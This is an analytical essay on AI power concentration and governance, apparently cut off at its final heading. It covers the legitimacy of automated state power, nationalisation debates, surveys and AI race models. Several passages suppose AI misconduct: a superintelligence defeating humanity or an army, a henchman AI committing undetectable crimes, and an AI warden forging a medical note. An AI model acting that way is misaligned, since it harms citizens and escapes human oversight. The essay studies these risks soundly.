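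Dickens illustrates this with a hypothetical in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The system would defeat the army if the president sent it to capture the data centres, and the agency would refuse if Congress ordered it to hand the system over.

Dickens bases the second premise on arguments that a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity. He reasons that a superintelligence that could win for itself could also win for its controller. Readers who reject those arguments have no reason to accept the premise, but the loss of cooperation should still worry them, because it requires only machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials.

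The DARPA example also assumes that the system obeys the programme head over the president, Congress and the courts. Alignment alone doesn't imply this, because the builders could have made the system put court orders above the programme head's orders. In that case the coup would fail at the first illegal command.

The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest, because a controller who could abolish elections might not do so. If a country stops being a democracy as soon as somebody *could* abolish its elections at will, then 5 follows almost immediately. But if 5 means that people will actually lose their votes and liberties, Dickens needs a further premise about how controllers and their successors will behave over their lifetimes. He says little about this in his essay.

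Dickens allows two exceptions. One is that AI progresses slowly and control stays widely distributed at every step. This requires that no new generation of AI be strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Suppose, to simplify, that strength adds up, and that a developer runs 10 copies of a new system while other people hold 100 copies of the old one. The new copies can't take over if each is as strong as five old ones, because their total strength is 50 against 100, but they can if each is as strong as 20, which gives them 200.

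He doesn't think anyone should count on this. The best systems need supercomputers, their hardware gets more expensive with each generation, and companies have strong incentives not to share them. Wide distribution would also increase the risks of misuse and misalignment, and he suspects the benefits wouldn't justify those risks. Even if the technology still allows institutions to check rulers, they may be too slow to do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last hundred years of change compressed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A court that takes a year to hear a case could do little to stop a coup at that speed.

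His other exception is a superintelligence that protects liberal democracy and refuses any order that would violate civil liberties. A small group would still control its training, so Dickens hopes they can be placed under oversight before they become too powerful. The law might require developers to allow audits of their training process and to steer the system towards valuing democracy. He admits it isn't at all obvious how such laws would work or who could enforce them.

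### Handover, Oppenheimer and rival systems

One reader of Dickens's *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* replied that DARPA would probably hand its AI system to the government voluntarily, because seizing power isn't in its culture, and that officials would see what was coming and step in earlier. The reader added that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not take over the country. Dickens answered that DARPA was only a stand-in for whoever builds such a system first. The reader said the same would be true of most organisations able to build one, and mentioned an Anthropic project that uses AI to fix security flaws instead of exploiting them.

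The head of an agency that builds a superintelligence might hand it over to the president. This is a good objection to the idea that whoever builds such a system will probably seize power with it, because institutional habits matter and most people who run research programmes have never attempted a coup. But a handover gives the president the same opportunity to seize power. It protects citizens only if the president is still restrained after receiving the system.

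The American nuclear monopoly is a weaker precedent for government control of aligned AI than it seems. Oppenheimer designed a weapon but had no command over the aircraft, crews and soldiers needed to use it. Even a president with a nuclear monopoly needed the cooperation of millions of people, because a bomb can destroy a city but can't police it. The United States held that monopoly until 1949 and didn't use it to rule the world, which is some evidence that democracies can show restraint. An aligned AI system that could also staff the police and the army would be a much harder test of that restraint.

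Handover also doesn't help foreigners. As the same reader pointed out, more than 95% of the world's people aren't American, and they would have no say in what an American government did next.

Other readers doubted that a single system would dominate. Several superintelligences might exist at once and check one another, for example by exposing attempts to manipulate the public. Whether this works depends on who controls them. If the president controls all of them, they provide no more of a check than a single system would. But if the legislature, the courts and the opposition each have a system of similar strength, each can inspect what the executive's systems are doing and warn the public.

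Fisher argues that passing laws won't be enough against an executive branch with superintelligent AI, because ordinary oversight couldn't keep up. He proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to expand their own oversight while humans stay in charge of it. For example, a parliamentary committee that can now read a few hundred surveillance warrants a year might read them all. It would need the legal right to see the files, and its own hardware so that the executive couldn't switch its system off. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth power alongside people, the state and companies, with checks among all four. They acknowledge that their design presupposes a liberal democracy, so it is a way to preserve divided power where it already exists.

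### A system that obeys the law before any official

If one system will do most of the state's work, its designers can try to build a check on rulers into it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose doing this with law-following agents, which would have legal duties but no legal rights. Threatening the agent's superior with punishment would not achieve the same thing. An AI henchman, which has no legal limits built in, would avoid crimes that might get its boss into trouble but commit those it expected nobody to discover. A law-following agent would refuse to commit either kind.

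Human agents already have their own duty to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* quotes the proposal's claim that the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, assumes this duty. Without it, a boss could profit by having someone else break the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The AI isn't a "person" under the relevant statute, the staff it deceived did nothing wrong on purpose, and the state itself may be immune from suit. A law-following AI warden would not have forged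 the note, so requiring AI to follow the law would help citizens even if no one attempted a coup.

Even if an AI system is designed to obey the law, someone has to decide what the law is. Suppose the president orders the system to detain the organisers of a protest under an emergency statute. Government lawyers call the order valid, outside lawyers disagree, and no court has ruled. If the system relies on its own reading of the statute, the company that trained it has gained a good deal of political power. If it defers to the government's lawyers, the president effectively judges the legality of presidential orders. Waiting for a court protects the organisers better, but in a real emergency people may die because of the delay. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how a system should handle legal doubt, how much risk of illegality it may run, and which laws it must follow. They are more confident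 that it should follow central parts of constitutional and criminal law than that it should follow minor regulations.

Laws written for people may also fit machines badly. Kolt and colleagues point out that some acts are harmless when humans do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal ideas such as intent don't transfer easily to software. Surveillance is a likely example. A legal system may let police follow a suspect through public streets partly because it takes several officers, but an AI system that followed every citizen every day might break no rule. One of Dickens's readers similarly argued that a superintelligence could manipulate public opinion to get almost any political result without breaking the law.

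Rulers can also change the law, which is a greater difficulty. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The government had already arrested or excluded the Communist deputies, and armed Nazi paramilitaries surrounded the deputies as they voted. An AI system that strictly followed the law might have refused to help with some of these actions. But if it treated the Act as valid, it would have enforced the cabinet's decrees, and its reliability would have made them harder to resist.

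Designers could instead tie the system to a fixed core of rights that no later statute can override. They would then face the problem Dickens identifies in his second exception. The system would have to be incorrigible on this point, meaning nobody could correct it, which rules out some approaches to alignment and makes the technical problem harder. If the designers defined democracy wrongly, they couldn't fix the mistake, and a permanent instruction to protect democracy could have severe unforeseen side effects. It would also stop people from ever adopting a better form of government. In effect, citizens would accept a limited loss of control to an AI system to avoid losing control to a ruler.

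A reader suggested using a correctable AI researcher to design the uncorrectable guardian. Another replied that people would then have the same difficulty trusting the researcher. As a compromise, several bodies could correct the system together, much as many constitutions require more than an ordinary majority for amendments. If a change needed approval from the legislature, the highest court and a referendum, one ruler couldn't order it alone, and the public could still repair a mistake. This seems better than either extreme, but it wouldn't have helped much in Germany once one party controlled every body whose consent was needed.

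### A state too weak to govern

A government could avoid many of these dangers by keeping AI out of its work, but O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of that approach. Citizens would miss out on better public services, regulators might need trusted AI to supervise the AI that companies use, and foreign rivals might use AI anyway. A state that falls far behind the people it governs may also be unable to protect them from criminals or powerful companies.

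*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" to describe two dangers. One is a "despotic Leviathan" (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's word for the state), which overpowers society. The other is an "absent Leviathan", which can't enforce laws or provide services. Liberty survives in the corridor between them, where the state is capable but society is strong enough to control it. Acemoglu and Robinson call such a state a "shackled Leviathan".

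*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with a language model's scores for the power of state and society over time. In Britain both grow together and the country stays in the corridor. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave it for state dominance. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with scores of about 3.2 for both. Colombia scores higher, at about 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society, but never builds a strong state. These scores are weak evidence for the theory, since the model may well have been trained on the book's conclusions. The account of Congo also places Mobutu's surge of state power before a collapse around independence in 1960, although he took lasting power only in 1965.

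AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Bullock and colleagues trace its effects on individual decisions by officials, the structure of agencies, and how citizens influence government. An agency that automates its decisions on benefits can treat similar cases alike and answer within minutes, but it can also punish a whole district for voting against the government without any caseworker having to agree. If private groups gain powerful AI and the agency doesn't, they can flood it with fraudulent claims faster than its staff can check them. People then stop expecting the state to work, and it loses authority to whoever can provide order.

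Buying the technology won't necessarily prevent this. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which a government's fraud-detection model correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed didn't exist. The tax department still acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slow governments will either fragment or shrink to a few core functions. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns that a government that adopts AI too slowly lets bad actors outmaneuver it, while one that moves too fast, with too few safeguards, risks AI surveillance.

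Some protections against despotism therefore create other risks. Wide access to powerful AI, for example, can arm groups that a weak state can't control. Bullock and colleagues recommend tools that protect privacy, meaningful human oversight within automated agencies, and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. These would let the state become more capable while society keeps some control over it. A government can't use the corridor framework to determine how much capability it can safely add before those controls catch up.

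## Legitimacy: the ethical arguments and public opinion

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule and from ruling well. A capable state whose courts and legislature keep it within the law may still have no right to do some of the things it does. Legitimacy is also distinct from alignment. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) points out that legitimacy concerns what right somebody had to set a system's objectives for everyone else.

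Suppose a government that won a fair election hands its welfare office and police control room to an aligned AI system. Benefit claims that took six weeks now take six minutes, fraud falls, and patrols reach burglaries sooner. A year later, the system stops a disabled man's benefit and sends officers to search his flat because his spending resembles that of people who hide income. He wants to know what gives the state the right to do this.

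In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) explains why the man is owed an answer even if the system works well. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects when they cannot shape yours. Anyone with such power over the man might wrongly interfere with him and stands above him as a superior. If a few people hold it over everybody, citizens no longer govern themselves together. Lazar thinks the holders of power can meet these objections only if they use it for the right ends, in the right way, and with a right to hold it. In this case that means good outcomes, accountability, and consent or authorisation. Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for the right way of using power, but here it covers the whole right to rule.

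### Consent and authorisation

The man never agreed to any of this. He could have refused the benefit only by going hungry, and nobody can opt out of the police. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find that automated decision systems often fail a test of consent because people can't avoid them and can't see enough of how they work to know what they would be consenting to. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens collectively give officials permission to decide.

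The government will be partly right when it says that the election gave it this permission, since ministers don't need a new mandate every time they buy new equipment. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that powers the law has already made legitimate, such as a company's power to hire and fire, need no second approval. But they think that when automation changes who decides or what the decision-makers can do, it creates a new relationship of power that needs its own authorisation.

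Their example is COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over pretrial detention that only the state had held before. Lazar observes that previously no individual could sway bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do it by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. In the invented country, somebody likewise decided how odd a person's spending must look before the police search a home. If a contractor chose that threshold, or a minister chose it after the election without telling parliament, voters had not authorised either of them to do so.

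Authorisation also has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to appoint 100 special litter constables and keeps no record of whom it picked. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, nothing distinguishes the constable from any other stranger giving orders, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority. People must also be able to withdraw their permission. In the invented country, this means a new government must gain control of the police system on the day it takes office. If the system would help a defeated minister stage a coup, the voters have lost their power to withdraw permission, even though they once gave it freely.

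A ministry might ask the system what voters would accept instead of asking the voters. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a proposal by Levine and colleagues for AI that works out in advance what objections the people affected would raise. It contrasts this with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that justification requires actual discussion with those people, and it cites evidence that today's language models are poor stand-ins for them on contested ethical questions. Better models may predict objections more accurately, but even if the system predicted the disabled man's objection word for word, he would have no way to make anyone act on it. The same paper reports that Gabriel and Keeling (2025) want the principles that regulate AI to come from fair processes that people can justify to one another in public, which an accurate guess about citizens'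 opinions doesn't provide.

### Accountability

Citizens can hold the system's users to account if they can see what it does, contest its decisions and get wrong ones reversed. Lazar imagines a state that always acts for good reasons but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it follows its own rules. He thinks this state couldn't be legitimate, because people who can't tell whether the state treats them as equals aren't its equals. Officials therefore owe explanations to the disabled man and to the public, which authorised them to act.

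Lazar asks only that officials be able to explain any decision if someone calls on them to, and explaining how the whole system decides can be enough when little is at stake for each person. A home search is serious, so the man should get reasons specific to his case. Abiri suggests short letters in plain language and a review by someone impartial. The police can fairly reply that publishing the exact spending pattern that triggers a search would teach fraudsters how to avoid one. The government could publish the limits on searches and let a court inspect the exact rule in private.

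Decisions become difficult to contest because an AI system makes them much faster than people can review them. Suppose a system handles 10 million claims a year and gets 1% of them, or 100,000, wrong. If a tenth of those claimants appeal and the tribunal can hear 5,000 cases a year, the backlog grows by 5,000 a year. A second AI system could hear the appeals, but *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) objects that this adds complexity without adding any human understanding or responsibility. It calls for an unbroken chain of authorisation that ends in a human being, because only a person can bear responsibility for a decision. The second system could still help by finding obvious mistakes quickly, provided that harder cases reach a judge.

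*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens (information, debate and judgment) to rate such arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing. A welfare office that publishes its rules, gives reasons for its decisions and obeys an independent tribunal would be at least adequate. The rating drops to strained if information depends on self-reporting, as it would if only the police counted how often the system sent officers to the wrong flat. An elected government could therefore have a good claim to use a system for welfare and a poor claim to use the same system for policing.

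### Good outcomes, and whether they are enough

A fall in burglary counts in the government's favour, but an average can hide unfair treatment of some groups. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) draws on John Rawls's theory of justice, which applies to the main institutions of a society. Gabriel argues that AI now shapes how those institutions work, so these AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes. A police system that cut burglary by searching one poor district ten times as often as the rest would fail this test, even if it made most people safer.

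Some philosophers think a government's legitimacy depends only on how good its outcomes are. The best known is probably Richard Arneson, who defended a "purely instrumental" account of democratic legitimacy in 2003. Lazar cites this account in order to reject it. In Arneson's view, a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and only the good it does can justify anyone having that power. Democracy deserves support where it produces better results than the alternatives. On this view, if a wise and kind ruler with an aligned AI system produced better results than democracy, there would be no grounds for objection.

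This view is fairly persuasive. Suppose an unelected council could use such a system to prevent 10,000 early deaths a year that an elected government would allow. It would be hard to tell the families that procedure mattered more. Lazar accepts that a good enough end could justify unequal and even authoritarian means, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve a comparable end. Even then, he thinks some of the original wrong would remain. So the disagreement depends partly on whether the council is the only way to save those lives.

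The traditional case for rule by experts is that voters and their representatives know too little. Aligned AI weakens this case because it would advise an elected government as competently as it would advise a council of experts. The elected government would do worse only if it ignored the advice or chose worse goals. Voters may well do both, but the council would then have to defend its own goals, and technical competence helps much less with that. Skill at forecasting crime, for example, doesn't settle how many innocent people the police may search to prevent one burglary.

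The critics' argument also requires a ruler who is reliably benevolent and citizens who can tell that this is so. Anyone who judges governments purely by results has reason to want published records, courts and elections, because these let people discover when a ruler has stopped being benevolent and respond. Arneson and Lazar could therefore support much the same institutions in practice. They would still disagree about a ruler whom everyone knew to be better than any elected government, and an aligned AI system could make that case less far-fetched.

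### Nationalisation and company control

In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singapore bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna's column *Who should own AI?* (2026) sets out their case before answering it. Baig and Annett compare AI with nuclear technology, which states control because it can supply clean power or weapons of mass destruction. They worry that a handful of companies will turn economic power into political power. They also argue that, in fairness, the public may deserve a dividend, because publicly funded research led to today's AI and its training data came from all of us. In DBS Economics & Strategy's *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast about their article, they answer critics who say that nationalisation is too late or unfeasible, that it would harm innovation, or that government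 is the problem. They cite the record of publicly owned strategic assets in the twentieth century.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman takes a more radical position. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he argues that "oligarchs" can't be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction. He says people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether the researchers who predict catastrophe are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. Lazar similarly objects to power that nobody can inspect, though a military laboratory might be no easier to inspect. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman calls nationalisation a question of sovereignty that "the people must win". He wants the owners to get nothing and proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets an American president direct private industry for national defence.

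A president who seized the AI companies by stretching an emergency law would be acting in the people's name while bypassing their elected representatives in Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

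Adam Thierer opposes both outright state ownership and "soft" versions such as government equity stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets discover which ideas work through constant competition, whereas under public ownership officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He also fears that public ownership would threaten free speech, and thinks general taxes and regulation can address the legitimate concerns. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier likewise favour regulation like that for airlines and drug companies, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier's own site, Schneier on Security, goes further and calls for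 a public takeover in that event, without a golden parachute for executives or investors.

Khanna thinks the nuclear analogy fails because a state can restrict access to uranium but not to code and know-how that have already spread across borders. He expects nationalised laboratories to produce slower and less capable AI, though perhaps safer AI. Most of the industry consists of chipmakers, data centres and small firms building applications, to which the argument from catastrophe barely applies. He wants the state to act as a referee that tests and certifies high-risk systems, but he also says it must "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a meltdown. His position on the most powerful models is therefore closer to Baig and Annett's than his headline suggests. They differ mainly over whether the state must own the company to control those models.

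Public ownership alone would not make control legitimate. States own nearly all the world's police forces, including those of dictatorships, and nobody thinks this ownership alone gives a secret policeman the right to search a flat. In the invented country, nationalising the supplier would remove a private shareholder's influence over the search threshold and send the profits to the treasury, but the disabled man would still need a law that authorised the search, reasons for it and a tribunal. Kalash suggests that small public stakes could give AI companies more political and social legitimacy, but with the limited voting rights he recommends, citizens would gain money and no additional say.

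Companies have a respectable claim of their own. They built the systems, the law lets them sell what they build, and an unhappy customer can usually go elsewhere. This is a good claim to run a business, but it is much weaker when a company's rules decide what people may say or which benefits they receive, since someone claiming benefits can't take her case to a rival welfare office. Meta's Oversight Board is a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Abiri concludes from this example that such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company having so much power over public debate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives its lowest grade for legitimacy to private bodies that exercise quasi-governmental power with no democratic authorisation.

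An elected government therefore has a better claim than a company to run welfare and policing, provided it meets the other standards. The two claims are much closer in strength when nobody can vote the government out. A company would have good reason to refuse to help such a government spy on its critics, even though the company would have no right to rule.

### People outside the controlling state

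Elections can't authorise a government to rule people who have no vote in them. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a US government directive. The controls cut off users worldwide before the government lifted them, according to the New Statesman's *Who owns the future?* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, describes how such a decision could cut off a bank's AI assistant while a traveller is asking it about a suspicious payment. An outage in a hospital could do more harm. American voters could in principle punish the officials responsible, but people abroad who can't vote in US elections have no such recourse.

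One common view in political philosophy is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This principle is attractive but hard to apply, because nearly every large decision affects somebody abroad, and a country couldn't hold a worldwide vote each time it changed an export rule. A narrower principle gives a say only to people who have to obey the state's rules. On this view, cutting off Singapore's access to an AI system may be inconsiderate or unjust, but it isn't an attempt to rule Singapore. Using the system to police another country's streets or decide what its people may read would be an attempt to rule that country.

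The invented country's welfare and police system could easily govern people who have no vote, such as a foreign resident the police search or an applicant abroad whose visa it refuses. They may have no claim to vote in national elections, but they can still receive reasons for a decision, appeal to a tribunal and have a wrong decision reversed, because those protections depend on citizenship only if the law says so. Accountability therefore extends across borders more easily than authorisation does.

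Another remedy is to stop depending on the controlling state. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) argues that American companies would still be subject to US law if they moved their data centres to Canada, so Canada needs public AI of its own. Canadians could then vote out the government that controls it, but most countries couldn't afford to do the same. Even richer countries find it difficult. The New Statesman article reports that more than a third of the companies backed by Britain's Sovereign AI Fund are American-owned, and that the government attached no conditions to stop them leaving Britain or being sold to a large technology company.

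An international body could give outsiders a formal voice. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) warn against judging such arrangements only by whether they avoid bad outcomes, because that overlooks the procedures that give them a right to govern. A global agency run by the three or four states with the strongest AI systems might prevent accidents well and still rule everyone else without their consent.

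### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whom people want in control. The three RAND researchers surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the country. They first asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 48% answered 10 and 78% answered 6 or more. The wording probably raised these figures, because few people object to oversight by an entity described as responsible.

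They then asked about increasingly capable AI: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and the US government and private firms each got moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who had thought carefully about the question and trusted nobody on the list would also have chosen it.

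In this survey, 72% of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. The coefficients in the researchers' statistical model imply that, holding other factors constant, each additional point of concern about China was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". Each additional point of importance placed on monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership and about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government. Concern about a rival seems to increase support for control by people's own government, while concern about safety seems to increase support for shared control more.

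Other surveys asked about regulating or using AI rather than controlling it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles figures from several of them, including Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust among Americans, the share who trust a body minus the share who don't.

| Survey | What people judged | Result |
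|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Their own government, to regulate AI responsibly | United States 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed; global average 54%; Indonesia 76%; Singapore 81% |
| Pew Research Center, 25 countries, 2025 | Foreign and regional powers, to regulate AI effectively | Median trust: European Union 53%, United States 37%, China 27% |
| Morning Consult, United States, 2026 | Various people and bodies, to use AI responsibly | Respondents themselves +16, AI companies −14, large technology companies −18; the federal government scored below AI companies |

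Americans have little trust in their government, but in the Stanford HAI compilation, more of them expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough (41%) than to go too far (27%). CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports on three rounds of an international survey between March and August 2025, in which people trusted AI chatbots but not the companies that make them. Respondents also thought that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* cites a King's College London poll in Britain, in which 65% expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected them to be shared fairly.

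These poll results don't settle who has a right to control an aligned system. Singapore's government doesn't have a better claim than the American one just because it scores nearly three times as high. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish descriptive legitimacy, which is people's belief that a body holds power rightfully, from normative legitimacy, which is whether it does. People can misjudge an organization, as they did Enron and Volkswagen before learning what the companies had been doing. Mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, software looks objective, and its owners often keep its workings secret. A government that controlled an aligned system could also use it to shape the opinions that polls measure.

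An answer to a pollster is also too vague to authorise anybody. The people who chose a multinational partnership in the RAND survey didn't say which countries should belong to it, what it would be allowed to do or how anyone could dismiss it, and they can't withdraw their answer if they regret it. High trust would still make a system easier for a government to run, because people cooperate more readily with authorities they accept. Low trust can push officials to publish more and allow more appeals. Survey answers from the disabled man's country might predict whether its citizens would tolerate automated searches, but they wouldn't show whether the state was entitled to search his flat.

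## Models of rivalry between states

A government that wants to skip appeals, published rules or a slow vote in parliament can argue that a rival state won't wait. If the rival gains a strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to impose its will on others, citizens who insisted on checks at home may end up under foreign rule with none. The strength of this argument depends on what a state gains by being first, what it risks by hurrying, and what it believes its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes each of these factors explicit. It can show how much a conclusion depends on particular assumptions about the stakes, though it can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

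### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing to build superintelligence in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected it to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leading state find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines. He also thought a dictator with such a lead could rule permanently through obedient robot police, and concluded that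 democracies had to build superintelligence first.

He also wanted a long lead for safety, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to check that it can control its systems and still finish first.

Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be unstable. Cold War arms control left each side with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, cheating would bring a huge advantage. He preferred that the United States pull clearly ahead and then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

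That plan needs a comfortable lead. The Cipher Brief's 2026 opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead in frontier models at two to three months, though people once assumed it was more than a year. If that rough figure is about right, the United States is now in the kind of close race that Aschenbrenner considered most dangerous.

### How a close race reduces safety

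*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the connection between leads and safety mathematically. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) built on this model.

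Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which would be worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s* − *d* is no greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, so the safest level the leader can afford is

*s* = *d*/*e*

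up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4. If the teams are completely hostile, it can afford only 0.2. This supports Aschenbrenner's point about a healthy lead, but it also shows that halving the enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If the teams are completely hostile and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

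Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information also increases the danger in this model. In the same setting, two teams that don't know either team's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 1/2, which makes the chance of disaster 50% instead of 67%. A leader that knows its rival is just behind has to give up nearly all its precautions, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has to allow for an average rival.

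Arms control depends on inspection, which may help rivals who have agreed to hold back but make things worse between rivals who are simply racing. The teams in the 2016 model choose once and can't agree to slow down, so they can use information only to work out how much safety they must sacrifice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep adjusting their speed, so each can respond if it sees the other accelerate. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slow pace.

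### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The next month, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to acquire it would be self-defeating. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a strategic advantage and that states are rational and know this. From these assumptions they derive three barriers a state would have to overcome.

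A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent to another state's superintelligence project has reason to attack before the project is finished. It would hold off only if it didn't recognise the significance of superintelligence, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. A rival that doesn't recognise the significance isn't racing, so there is no race to win. The project is unlikely to stay secret, because data centres of the necessary size are very hard to hide. If both sides expect to win, the race is too close to leave either of them time for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can steal the system keeps up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

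A state that avoids war could still lose control of its AI system. Katzke and Futerman reason that only very rapid progress would give a state an advantage over every army and every other AI system, since rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. Rapid progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. A system that could defeat all the world's armies could also defeat its maker's, so a state gains no strategic advantage from a system it can't align. Tests of current models give some indication of how much unreliable behaviour already limits military use.

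If the state keeps control, the few people who run the AI system have the same advantage over their own country that the country has over its rivals. An American victory might then destroy the democracy it was meant to defend, as Dickens argues.

The barriers compound. In a hypothetical example, a democracy with an 80% chance of avoiding war, an 80% chance of keeping control and a 70% chance of remaining a democracy afterwards has only about a 45% chance of managing all three.

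Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their numerical example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their text requires the racer to get 2 and the other state 0. The printed table reverses these two payoffs, which would make holding back best in every case. With the payoffs the text requires, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than 11%. Verification, they therefore say, "could be far from perfect" and still work.

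Another of their examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China wouldn't build. Whether 11% or 90% is closer to the truth depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

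### A worked game

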